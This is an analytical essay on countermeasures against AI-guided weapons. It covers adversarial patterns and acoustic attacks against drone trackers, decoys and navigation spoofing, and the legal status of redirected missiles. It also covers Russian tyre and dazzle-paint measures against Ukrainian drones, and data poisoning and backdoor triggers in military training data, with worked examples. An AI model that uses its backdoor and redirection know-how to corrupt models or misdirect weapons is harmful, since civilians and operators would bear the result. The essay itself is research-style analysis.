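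Haze or dusk would lower the correlation much less. If the whole scene fades to (5, 5, 1, 1), the correlation is still exactly 1, because the formula removes differences in overall brightness and contrast. To lower it, someone has to change which areas are light and which are dark.

Whether 0.58 saves the target depends on the threshold. A weapon that requires 0.7 would reject the match, and one that requires 0.5 would accept it. The size of the stored image matters too. In an image of 100 pixels, half of them bright, darkening one bright pixel leaves a correlation of 0.98. An image of a whole airfield is therefore hard to defeat by altering one aircraft, while a close-up of the aircraft is easier. (The War Zone thought that spoiling such a match was the likeliest purpose of the tyres on Russian bombers.)

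The weapon compares the stored image with every part of its view and picks the best match. To redirect it, a defender would have to provide a better match elsewhere in that view. An ordinary decoy, built without AI, could do this. If the decoy appeared as (9, 8, 1, 1), it would score 0.996, compared with 0.58 for the half-covered target.

A correlator applies a fixed formula and, unlike a neural network, isn't trained on images, so it lacks the odd sensitivities that led a neural network to classify a turtle as a rifle. An input that defeats a correlator is therefore not an adversarial example in the strict sense, and its success is little evidence that a similar method would work against a detector.

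That distinction may matter less in future. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) presents a neural network that estimates a drone's position and heading from its view of the ground, without satellite navigation. A weapon guided by such a network could in principle be vulnerable to adversarial patterns on the ground. Some evidence comes from a related task, visual odometry, in which software uses changes in a camera's view to estimate how far it has travelled. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Nemcovsky's team, whose patches badly distorted those estimates in simulation and real trials.

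### Why redirecting a weapon is harder than blinding it

A defender blinds a weapon by making it find no target or lose the one it had. Redirecting it means making it follow or choose something else. The difference is already visible in the mathematics of attacks on trackers. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026), which deals with drone trackers, gives the usual objective as

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(F(z,\,s_t+\delta),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{with}\quad|\delta|\le\epsilon$$

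Here F is the tracker, z is the stored image of the target, $s_t$ is the current frame, and $y_t$ is the target's true position. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than ε, that maximizes the error L, regardless of which wrong position the tracker outputs.

To redirect the tracker, the attacker has to choose a false position $y_t^*$ and minimise the error relative to that:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L\big(F(z,\,s_t+\delta),\,y_t^*\big)\quad\text{with}\quad|\delta|\le\epsilon$$

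To redirect a guided weapon, an attacker must make the weapon's model give the one answer that serves the attack, in frame after frame, as the weapon turns and the view changes. Hanfeld's team points out that an attacker who merely pushes the answer away from the truth can't control where it goes, and might even improve the model's performance.

A weapon can be redirected only to something it still has the speed and time to reach. Blinding also depends on timing. A missile that loses its target in the last second may hit it anyway on its existing course, and one that loses it much earlier may have time to search again.

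*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound instead of a pattern to disrupt tracking, and counted lost and switched targets separately. A drone's camera hangs in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a small gyroscope to keep the camera steady. Sound at the right frequency shakes the gyroscope, so the gimbal corrects for a movement that didn't happen and swings the camera. If another person or car is in the right place, the tracker may mistake it for the target.

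In simulation, the tracker switched to the chosen object in 75.0 per cent of runs. In another 18.6 per cent it lost its target, even though the team had designed the attack to cause a switch. In comparison runs with no attack, strong simulated gusts made one tracker lose its target in 75 per cent of runs but never made it switch to the other object.

The team had to study an identical gimbal before the attack and needed live information on the positions of the drone, the target and the second object. In the main version, someone also had to attach a sound-producing device to the drone beforehand. The second object was 1 to 2 metres from a walking target, or in the next lane if the target was a car. The attack had an overall success rate of 95.5 per cent in bench and flight tests on a commercial drone, but a defender could hardly arrange the same conditions for an incoming missile.

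A tracker that is harder to blind may be easier to redirect. The two trackers designed to cope with similar-looking objects or camera movement switched targets more often than their simpler counterparts, because they kept following the wrong object where a simpler tracker would have lost track.

### Experiments on drones that follow people

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih et al., 2025) tested printed patterns against drones that follow and film their owners. The tracker stores an image of the person and draws a box round the best match in each new frame. The drone turns to keep the box centred, and moves forward or back to keep it the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone moves closer, as it would if the person had walked away.

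The attack exploits this. The person being followed opens an umbrella printed with a computed pattern, and the tracker puts a small box on part of the umbrella. The distance at which the drone stops is

$$d=\lambda\,r\,d_0$$

where $d_0$ is the starting distance, r is the length of the false box as a share of the umbrella's, and λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person. If the two are the same size and the box is a quarter as long as the umbrella, a drone that starts at 12 metres stops at 3. The camera picks up finer detail as the drone approaches, so the team also computed "progressive" patterns over a series of distances, to make the box keep shrinking.

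In digital tests with full knowledge of the tracker, the progressive patterns had an average success rate of 53.6 per cent across strict and lenient criteria, compared with 36.0 per cent for a control umbrella showing an ordinary photograph of the tracked person. With a person and a place not used in designing the patterns, the rates were 34.0 per cent for the patterns and 12.6 per cent for the photograph.

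In the physical trials, the team measured how often the drone ended up within three distances of the person. The team chose 9 metres as the range of a net gun, 6 metres as the range of a projector attack on the drone's cameras, and half a metre as close enough to hit the drone with the umbrella.

| Test | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tracker, progressive pattern | 6 to 12 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
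| Known tracker, simpler pattern | 6 to 12 m | 100% | 86 to 100% | 0% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. In the tests with known trackers, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand, rather than flying it, until the box was back to its original size. The person and the place were the same as in the training videos. If the seven starting distances were a metre apart, four of them already met the 9-metre criterion before anyone opened the umbrella.

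Each commercial drone flew ten times, and the team did not know its software. These tests are therefore the better evidence, but only one of the team's umbrellas worked on these drones. Its pattern looked rather like a standing person, so it may have worked partly as a decoy, with the tracker settling on a small picture of a human. The commercial results include no ordinary photograph for comparison.

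Hanfeld's team tried to steer a palm-sized drone along a path instead of drawing it in. The drone follows a person by estimating their position from images of 160 by 96 pixels. A second drone carried two printed patches, computed with full knowledge of the target's model, and moved in front of the first drone to show it whichever patch would produce the desired false position. In digital tests, three patches gave much better control than one, which again suggests that redirecting a drone takes more than one pattern.

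In flight, the patches distracted the targeted drone from the person but steered it imprecisely. It was on average 0.47 metres from the chosen path when only the attacking drone was present, and 0.34 metres when a person was there too. The path spanned only a metre from side to side, so a drone hovering at its midpoint would never have been more than half a metre off. The team attributes part of the smaller error to where the person happened to walk.

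### From consumer drones to weapons

FlyTrap presents its umbrella partly as a defence against armed drones. However, an attack drone flies at whatever is in the tracker's bounding box rather than keeping its distance, so a small box on the umbrella still leads it to the person holding it. To protect the person, the pattern would have to make the tracker lose its target or move the box well to one side, and the experiment tested neither.

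Range is another obstacle. In the team's phone videos, the patterns worked well up to 20 metres and might still work at 30 or 40. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 20 metres in one second. At 500 metres, where the Ukrainian drone described earlier takes over from its pilot, the umbrella would look one twenty-fifth as wide as at 20 metres. Infrared patterns can have an even shorter range. Several in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) worked best against pedestrian detectors at 5 or 6 metres.

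No one appears to have published a test of a computed pattern against the seeker of a real missile. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, so the lack of published results does not prove that patterns fail. But no published experiment directly supports the idea that paint could turn a missile back towards the side that fired it. The closest experiments involve small, slow drones at short range.

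### Flares, smoke, decoys and false signals

Established countermeasures usually require less knowledge of the weapon's software. A flare produces a stronger infrared signal than the aircraft, so a heat-seeking missile may follow the flare instead, as *Missile detection and destruction robot using detection algorithm* (2024) describes. The missile's seeker typically has a field of view of only 1 to 2 degrees, which is 17 to 35 metres across at a distance of 1 kilometre, so it rarely finds the aircraft again after losing it. The crew doesn't have to compute anything, but a flare burns out quickly and they have to release it at the right moment.

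Smoke blocks the line of sight, so it works against a human operator as well as a camera, whatever software processes the images. Some kinds also block lasers or infrared. The defender must know the weapon is coming to use smoke, as with flares. The main practical advantage of a painted pattern, if it works at all, is that it needs no warning or activation.

A decoy can stay in place all day. It only has to resemble the target, which the defender owns and can copy, while an adversarial pattern has to exploit a model the defender has probably never seen. A good decoy can divert weapons that use correlators or detectors, and it may also deceive the person who chooses the target.

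A defender can jam or spoof the navigation signals used by a weapon that flies to coordinates. Jamming drowns the signals in noise, while spoofing replaces them with false ones and can redirect the weapon quite precisely. If a false signal makes the weapon's computer place it 500 metres east of its true position, the weapon corrects its course to the west and lands 500 metres west of the target. A second source of position data, such as the inertial unit, may expose the deception. A weapon that uses scene matching doesn't need the signals near the target, and The War Zone considered the Neptune's resistance to jamming a significant advantage.

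### When a redirected weapon threatens civilians

A missile that misses its target may hit civilians instead. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik asked who is responsible when a countermeasure against AI redirects violence towards civilians. In a shorter piece for the Lieber Institute, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, he imagined an army that uses adversarial turtles to make the enemy's automated guns fire on townspeople.

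The law of war permits most countermeasures as ruses. The side that fired the weapon normally remains the attacker, even if a countermeasure makes the weapon miss. The attacker must check that the target is military, take precautions to protect civilians, and call off the strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive. A defender must also take constant care to spare civilians, but does not have to weigh the expected harm against the military gain. If redirecting a weapon makes the defender an attacker, the defender takes on the attacker's duties as well.

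A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Using a printed sheet to blind or redirect a weapon is not violent in itself, and neither is a cyberattack, but lawyers increasingly judge such acts by their foreseeable violent effects.

The clearest case is when a defender takes complete control of a weapon. *Scenario 27*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes a state that hacks into an incoming missile and sends it back to a civilian neighbourhood. Under the Oslo Manual, a 2020 guide to the law of armed conflict that Kwik discusses, whoever seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use. The manual applies the same rule to partial interference if the defender intends the weapon to hit a chosen target, hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the defender only foresees that the weapon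 will become indiscriminate, the attacker's duties seem to stay with the side that launched it.

Kwik disagrees on that last point. He argues that foreseeing the harm should be enough to give the defender an attacker's duties, because the side that launched the weapon often cannot detect an adversarial pattern in advance. If the defender had no such duties either, nobody would be obliged to weigh the danger to civilians. On his view, a pattern that makes weapons waste their shots on imaginary tanks in an inhabited town could be an attack, even if the defender does not care what they hit. He compares this to the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably meant only to draw the bombs away from military targets.

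Kwik argues that patterns that only hide soldiers are much less likely to count as attacks, because they make the enemy's system less violent. That is reasonable for a gun that holds its fire when it detects nobody, but it fits a missile in flight less well, because a blinded missile may still explode somewhere unless it can abort safely. Blinding a missile is closer to Kwik's example of smoke, where the user cannot know whether the munition will hit its target, a field or a populated area. In his view, whether such cases count as attacks depends on how foreseeable the harm is.

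A defender might also make the weapon's software label soldiers as Red Cross staff. Faking protected status to gain an advantage can be perfidy, which the law forbids. Kwik leans toward the view that only a human can be deceived in the legal sense, so a false label inside a fully automatic weapon would not be perfidy. The case for perfidy is stronger if the label leads a human operator to cancel a strike.

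In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Lieber Institute, 2026), William Boothby, a retired senior legal officer of Britain's Royal Air Force, sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of a missile and uses it to cause harm. If it only deflects the missile, without directing it at anything else, he thinks the state that fired it probably remains the attacker. He calls his thoughts preliminary and expects many cases in between to be difficult. He leaves open whether a state that deflects a missile into a neutral neighbour's territory has used force against that neighbour.

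The lawyers Boothby and Kwik differ most over a defender who does not want to hit civilians but foresees that it will. Suppose an army protects a depot beside a housing estate with a pattern that reliably makes missiles veer towards the estate. In earlier work, Boothby called this kind of redirection a "parry", which leaves the attacker's duties with the side that fired the missile as long as the defender is not trying to use it as its own weapon. Kwik would give those duties to the defender because it knows where the missiles will land. On either view, the side that fires the missiles must still take precautions, especially once it has seen earlier ones go astray.

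Both approaches depend on what the defender knew or intended, which is hard to prove after an explosion. Kwik suggests inferring it from the design of the countermeasure. For example, if a backdoor makes a weapon change course on command, any harm that results is unlikely to be accidental. Probably only the side that launched the weapon can work out what went wrong inside it, so he recommends that the launching side keep proper records.

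## Altered vehicles and aircraft in the war in Ukraine

In late August 2023, satellite images showed objects on top of a few aircraft at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 kilometres from the Ukrainian border and the only permanent home of Russia's Tu-160 bombers. Sharper images soon showed that the objects were tyres. The War Zone found them on at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers, along the upper fuselage and, on some of the Tu-95s, along the wings. Later pictures showed other aircraft covered in tyres, including a Su-34 strike jet.

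### Why ground crews laid out tyres

The tyres would be a poor shield against small drones, which some observers took to be their purpose. Rubber burns well, so a small explosion that would otherwise only damage an aircraft could start a fire that destroys it. Crews also have to remove the tyres before each flight and put them back afterwards.

The War Zone thought it more likely that the tyres were meant to break up the bomber's outline in infrared and so defeat missiles that use scene matching. The timing fits this explanation, because Ukraine first used the land-attack Neptune, one such missile, on 23 August 2023, and the tyres appeared within days. Cruder drones had repeatedly attacked the base before then without prompting a similar measure.

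The location of Engels-2 fits this explanation less well. The new Neptune had a claimed range of about 400 kilometres, too short to reach the base without a smaller warhead and more fuel. Ukraine's donated Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles also match images, but Ukraine did not have permission to fire them into Russia. If the tyres were a defence against image matching, the crews put them out before Ukraine had an image-matching missile known to be able to threaten the base, perhaps as an early precaution. Russian forces were certainly worried about imaging seekers in general, judging by the bomber silhouettes they painted on the tarmac at Engels-2 and the mock submarine at a naval base.

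In September 2024, Schuyler Moore mentioned the tyres at a public discussion in Washington. She was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. The War Zone's article about her remarks, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, presented them as official confirmation of its theory, and many later reports repeat this.

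Moore's quoted remarks were much narrower. She described software that looks for a plane from above and said that once there are tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this a classic unclassified example. In the quotation she didn't mention Russia or any missile, and she cited no test and no intelligence about what the ground crews intended. Her remark is reasonable evidence that the US military knew of recognition models that tyres could confuse, but it doesn't establish that Russia had such models in mind, or that any weapon missed a bomber because of the tyres.

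Moore was also talking about trained models, whereas the scene-matching missiles in The War Zone's theory may rely on simple correlation. Tyres could defeat either kind of software without affecting the other.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from hidden compartments in cargo trucks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. The damage is evidence against the tyres only if the aircraft that burned were carrying them and if software, rather than a pilot, picked those aircraft out. Tyres on a bomber's wings will not stop a pilot who can see the bomber on a screen, or a tracker that has locked on to it with the tyres in place.

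### Striped trucks on the supply roads

The next well-documented case followed a Ukrainian campaign against Russian supply vehicles. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that his unit had developed the method. The corps modified the engines and communications of cheap fixed-wing drones to extend their range from about 50 kilometres to up to 250. It tested them in early winter and began using them in combat in January or February 2026. The officer said the corps chose targets far from the front because supplies there travel in large trucks and trains, along far more road than Russia can guard, while closer to the front they travel in backpacks and cars.

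Strikes in this middle zone quadrupled between February and May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting in The Telegraph. It also reports that Tochnyi, a group that works from public footage, located 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May. NDTV cites a separate count of about 150 since early May, by CNN and other analysts. The two counts probably overlap, and neither includes attacks that nobody filmed.

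Photographs of striped trucks began to circulate at the end of May. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described two patterns on KAMAZ and Ural heavy trucks, one of broadly straight zebra stripes and the other of leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the outside, including the wheels. Newdick could not tell whether the painters had put white over black or directly over the standard dark green. The Czech outlet iDNES.cz, in *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony*, called the brushwork rather amateurish.

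The scheme resembles "dazzle", which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. Russian accounts said from the start that the trucks' paint was meant to counter drones. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) described it as a measure against the optics of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone, and a Russian military blogger captioned one photograph in much the same terms. The press does not seem to have published any statement from the units that painted the trucks, but the timing and these accounts make the purpose fairly clear.

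### How a Hornet finds a truck

The Hornet is a polystyrene aircraft that costs about $6,000, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, or $4,600, according to The Telegraph. The Telegraph also reports that the Hornet's makers trained its recognition software on thousands of hours of video of Russian military vehicles.

In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin gave the fullest public account of how Ukraine's Hornet drone searches for targets. He says the drone does not have its current coordinates, only its starting point, its heading and the distance to travel. It flies to a road, turns to follow it, and switches on its recognition system to look for the types of object in its database. Kuzyakin offered this as proof that the Hornet has no "smart AI", but a program that does this is still a detector, and unfamiliar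 paint might cause it to make errors.

The Azov officer and Kuzyakin agree on this point, which makes it more credible because they are on opposite sides. The officer told Altman that AI identifies targets when a drone flies autonomously and also guides the final approach. He said the whole attack can run without an operator, but the unit's policy is that a person decides. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" sequence in which the operator picks an object, possibly one that the software has flagged, and the drone does the rest. One operator could then supervise several drones. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

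Paint therefore matters most while the drone is searching, before it locks on to a truck. According to iDNES.cz, the Russian channel Voenny Osvedomitel similarly doubted that black and white stripes against soil and vegetation would confuse software that follows a target by correlation.

### Whether stripes can hide a truck

Two academics interviewed by RFE/RL expect the stripes to have some effect. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, explained that a model learns to associate colours, textures and markings with a label. For Russian vehicles, these might include dark green paint and the letter Z. He said the dazzling patterns would "certainly" affect the detector if they were missing from its training images. Military designers also train models narrowly so that, for example, a model that detects military buses does not also detect school buses. The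 same narrowness may stop it from recognising a truck in strange paint. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that dazzle paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning outside the range of examples the model was trained on.

Woo and Lee's digital test makes this plausible, since even random patterns on car roofs greatly weakened their detector. The paint on the trucks covers more of the vehicle than those patterns did, but it doesn't change the truck's shape, shadow or position on the road. A detector trained on thousands of hours of video may rely on those more than on colour. Neither De Cubber nor Humphreys reported testing the Hornet's software, so they are reasoning from how such models generally behave.

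The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express was sceptical. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* summarises its view that dazzle worked against the optical rangefinders used to aim at large, distant ships, and that machine vision does not measure speed and distance in the same way. That is true, but it has little bearing on Humphreys's argument, because the stripes can make a truck look unfamiliar without distorting its apparent speed.

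Defense Express's other objections are stronger. It wrote that a zebra-striped truck in a Ukrainian operator's sights would gain little from its paint, except perhaps a psychological effect, and that an operator using a heat camera might not even notice the stripes. In Gazzetta.gr's *Το καμουφλάζ «ζέβρα» της Ρωσίας*, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promised to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos" and whatever else the Russians painted.

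Both are right when a person is looking at the truck. But an operator who supervises several drones may look mainly at what the software flags, and so would never see a truck it missed. An operator who watches the full video would notice a striped truck sooner than a green one. The value of the paint depends on how closely Ukrainian crews watch their screens while the drones are searching. Newdick similarly concludes that such paint makes sense only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see it, even through a camera.

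The stripes' effect on thermal cameras is harder to assess because the published accounts don't say which camera feeds the Hornet's recognition software. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, Modern Ghana's copy of a France 24 report, quotes two researchers on the question. Branka Marijan of the Canadian peace-research group Project Ploughshares noted that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and said the stripes would offer very little protection if the thermal camera does most of the detecting. Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI added that their effect also depends on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage.

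Several Russian commentators were also unimpressed. Charter 97's *Российские военные начали перекрашивать военную технику «под зебру»* (2026) quotes the channel Two Majors, which joked that the paint would help only if the truck drove in a herd of zebras. The channel said it had tried the picture on Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and that the chatbots recognised both the truck and the camouflage.

That test is weak evidence about the Hornet, because the chatbots run on powerful computers in data centres and were trained on an enormous range of pictures, while the $6,000 drone relies on a small onboard model and a more distant view. Still, Fang and colleagues' computed camouflage did fool such general-purpose models, whereas the truck's stripes apparently had no comparable effect.

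Even a sizeable effect might not protect a truck for long on a busy road. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software flags 90 per cent of the plain trucks it passes and 50 per cent of the striped ones. If three drones pass and their chances of detection are independent, a striped truck has a 12.5 per cent chance (0.5³) of escaping all three, compared with 0.1 per cent for a plain truck. In practice the passes would not be fully independent, because every drone carries much the same model, and paint that defeats the model outright would defeat it on every pass.

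### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expected any one design to work only for a short time. He told RFE/RL that developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and start the cycle again. Moore had made the same point about aircraft two years earlier. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures and have a model retrained on them, because an update that takes six months is useless if the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day.

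The advantage goes to whichever side is faster at its part of the cycle, repainting vehicles or updating the drones' model. If an updated model reaches the drones two weeks after a new pattern appears, and the Russians repaint every eight weeks, each pattern works for at most a quarter of its life. If the update takes six months and the Russians repaint every month, the drones never catch up. A single truck can be repainted quickly, but a whole fleet takes longer, and the old model can still recognize the trucks that haven't been repainted.

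Ukrainian developers can add stripes to existing pictures or computer models of trucks, so they may not have to photograph thousands of striped ones. Newdick notes that drone software can learn quickly in a digital environment. With enough different artificial patterns, a detector might learn to ignore paint and rely on shape. Retraining worked for RAND's radar detector, but only against reflectors in one fixed position. Newdick considers it unclear how hard it would be to train a detector to handle an endless variety of patterns.

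Developers could also train a drone to look for the stripes. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so any vehicle with them would be Russian. Most of Van Etten's computed patches had the same weakness. Marijan warned that software trained too heavily on one pattern might begin to flag a logo on a civilian van or a design printed on a building. On roads that soldiers share with civilians, such errors could kill people if the operator also missed them.

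RFE/RL suggested that the swirling design might be a step in this contest, because it saw the swirls in more recent pictures than the stripes. But Newdick's article showed both designs on 1 June, within days of the first zebra photographs. That left very little time for Ukraine to retrain its drones and for the Russians to notice and respond with a new design. It seems more likely that two groups of painters were working from the same general idea.

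Reports from later in the summer are even harder to interpret. Russian trucks around Mariupol began to appear in orange instead of the usual blue, according to TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір*. Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to Mariupol's exiled mayor, thought this might be an attempt to confuse AI, but also suggested that the blue paint had run out. A video showed a Russian van covered in mirror panels, which Kikar HaShabbat's *כדור דיסקו נייד* compared to a disco ball. Changing reflections might upset a detector that expects a fixed shape and colour, but in daylight they would also attract a human operator's attention. A Russian cargo ship, the *Mechta S*, appeared in Istanbul in geometric dazzle paint, according to UNIAN's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж*.

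Some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns too, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. This comes from a single sentence in an Economist article that Infobae republished in Spanish. The sentence does not give the type of drone or the number painted, so it is weak evidence that the practice exists and does not show whether it works. The idea is plausible because an interceptor that homes in by itself has to recognise a small, fast object, with little time for a person to intervene.

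By November, Russian troops had also begun to use decoys along the supply roads. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, which imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN suggests that the mannequins are meant for drones with machine vision. If so, a mannequin in a helmet is supposed to match something in the drone's database, whereas the stripes are supposed to keep a truck from matching anything in it. UNN adds that there are no reliable data on whether the mannequins work.

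Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting. It later told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster. That may be true, but Brave1 gave no figures and has an interest in saying so.

### What would establish an effect

The reports on the striped trucks from June to November 2026 contain opinions rather than measurements. Azov's officer told Altman on 9 June that Russia had no effective countermeasure to the campaign as a whole, but the first photographs of the paint were less than two weeks old at the time. Ukrainian drone operators called the stripes a visual trick with no real effect on the fighting, according to ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026). The operators could tell whether they had trouble recognising a striped truck, but it would be much harder for them to notice how many trucks their software had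 failed to show them.

Footage of a burning striped truck also would not settle whether stripes work. Stripes could help without protecting every truck, and the footage would not show whether the detector or a person had found this one. Ukrainian units choose which videos to release, and they would probably not release one of a drone flying over a striped truck without reacting. A photograph of an undamaged striped truck is equally weak evidence that stripes work, because most trucks on a road survive any given day.

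A count of losses would have to include the trucks that were not hit. If 3 of 150 destroyed vehicles had stripes, that would look like a success for the paint if a tenth of the trucks on the road were striped, and a failure if only one in a hundred was. The public strike counts give only the number of vehicles hit. Even with the traffic figures, small differences would take a long time to show up. Suppose that plain trucks are hit on a share $p_1$ of journeys and striped ones on a share $p_2$. The number of journeys of each kind needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, is roughly

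$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If the paint halved the risk from 2 to 1 per cent, detecting the difference would take about 2,300 journeys by striped trucks and as many by plain ones. The two groups would also have to use the same roads, at similar times and with similar protection, which they probably would not do. The Azov officer said the Russians were hanging nets deep behind the front and posting men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads, so a fall in losses could easily have nothing to do with the paint.

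A direct test would need far fewer vehicles. Testers could fly a Hornet repeatedly over a plain KAMAZ and a striped one, at the drone's normal search height and from many directions, and compare the detector's scores. A third truck in a single unusual colour would show whether the stripes matter or any unfamiliar paint has the same effect. Ukraine has the drones and could paint a captured truck in an afternoon. Its crews may already have better evidence, since some Hornets carry Starlink satellite terminals that could send back video of every truck the software missed. Either army would have good reasons to keep such results secret.

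None of the reports describes a pattern computed against a recognition model. The rough brushwork and the variety of designs suggest painters working by eye, though a photograph cannot rule out a computed design copied by hand. To compute a pattern against the Hornet, the Russians would want its software. The Russian commentator Yuri Knutov claims in Mail.ru's *Кнутов раскрыл секрет дронов ВСУ с искусственным интеллектом* that Russian forces brought a Hornet down by electronic means, studied it and worked out ways to counter it. He offers no evidence, and in the same interview he alleges that the drone's memory includes ambulances and civilians as targets, so his account needs independent support. If he is right about the capture, Russian engineers may be able to extract the model and test their designs on it before painting them on trucks.

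## Poisoned data in training sets and intelligence analysis

Data poisoning corrupts a model during training and can affect every copy that an army later installs, whereas paint on a truck has to mislead a model that is already trained. The attacker needs access to the data, and intelligence work offers several ways to get it because many people and companies handle the material between the sensor and the finished assessment.

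### Where an enemy could insert something

| Stage | What happens | What an enemy could insert |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | An agency records its own images and signals, buys satellite pictures and copies material from the web | Doctored web pages, altered files from a supplier, or real vehicles arranged to mislead |
| Labelling | Staff or contractors mark what each item shows | Wrong labels |
| Training | Developers often take a public model and train it further on their own data | A backdoor already present in the public model |
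| Updating | Developers retrain the model on material from operations | Scenes staged for the sensors |
| Retrieval | A language model searches documents to answer an analyst's question | False reports written to be found |
| Summary | The model condenses the results, and an analyst passes them on | Nothing new, but earlier falsehoods may lose the details that would expose them |

According to *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, cyber access is the most likely route to the data or the model. The study also describes an enemy who influences training without breaking into a network, using only camouflage, concealment and deception.

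Updating a model with data from the front makes it especially vulnerable to poisoning, because the enemy can choose what to display there. The National Academies treat this risk as an unavoidable trade-off for learning quickly. Retraining that could teach a drone to recognise striped trucks would also expose it to scenes the enemy had staged. An army that trains on video from a captured enemy drone runs a similar risk, because the enemy may have left the drone to be found.

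### Degradation, targeted error and backdoors

Suppose an army has 10,000 labelled aerial photographs, of which 1,000 show tanks. If an enemy corrupts 50 of the 10,000, or 0.5 per cent, the effect depends on which 50 they are.

If the enemy relabels 50 out of 1,000 photographs of ordinary tanks as lorries, the model will probably recognise tanks almost as well as before, because 950 correct examples remain. To make the model worse overall, the enemy would have to corrupt a much larger share of the photographs, and routine testing would then reveal the poor performance.

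An enemy can make a model miss one type of vehicle by mislabelling fewer images than it would need to degrade the model overall. If 60 of 10,000 training photographs show a certain air-defence vehicle and the enemy relabels 50 of them as lorries, five in six examples of that vehicle are wrong. Even if the model then misses the vehicle every time, its accuracy on a test with the same mix of photographs falls by only 0.6 percentage points. To find the fault, a tester would have to check each vehicle type separately, using labels from another source.

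For a backdoor, the enemy adds 50 photographs of tanks with an orange square on the roof and labels them all "lorry". The useful number here is the poisoned share of the examples that show a particular feature:

$$r=\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples with the feature and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. For tanks in general, r is about 5 per cent (50 out of 1,050). For orange squares it is 100 per cent, because no clean photograph contains one. Adding 90,000 more clean photographs would dilute the poison to about 0.05 per cent of the dataset but leave r for orange squares unchanged. If 100 honest photographs happened to show an orange square, r would drop to a third. A neural network doesn't count examples this simply, but the ratio shows why an attacker would choose a rare trigger.

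An ordinary test contains no orange squares, so it will not reveal the backdoor. The National Academies call testing every possible trigger intractable. If a marking can have any of 10 shapes, 10 colours, 10 sizes and 100 positions, there are 100,000 single markings and about 5 billion pairs.

*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps officer, describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker alters an image slightly but leaves its correct label in place. A person checking the data would notice a tank marked "lorry", but would find nothing wrong with a clean-label image. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks by 2018.

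### Experiments on military radar images

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) reports an experiment with radar images of eight vehicle types from the MSTAR collection. The researchers altered the images so that a meaningless detail always accompanied a given type of vehicle, then trained a classifier on them. When the detail was a single input value, the classifier was right 99.3 per cent of the time on test images with the same alteration and 92.7 per cent on clean ones. When the detail was grainy noise spread over the background, the scores were 99.9 and 82.2 per cent. The researchers did not alter the centre of the image, where the vehicle was.

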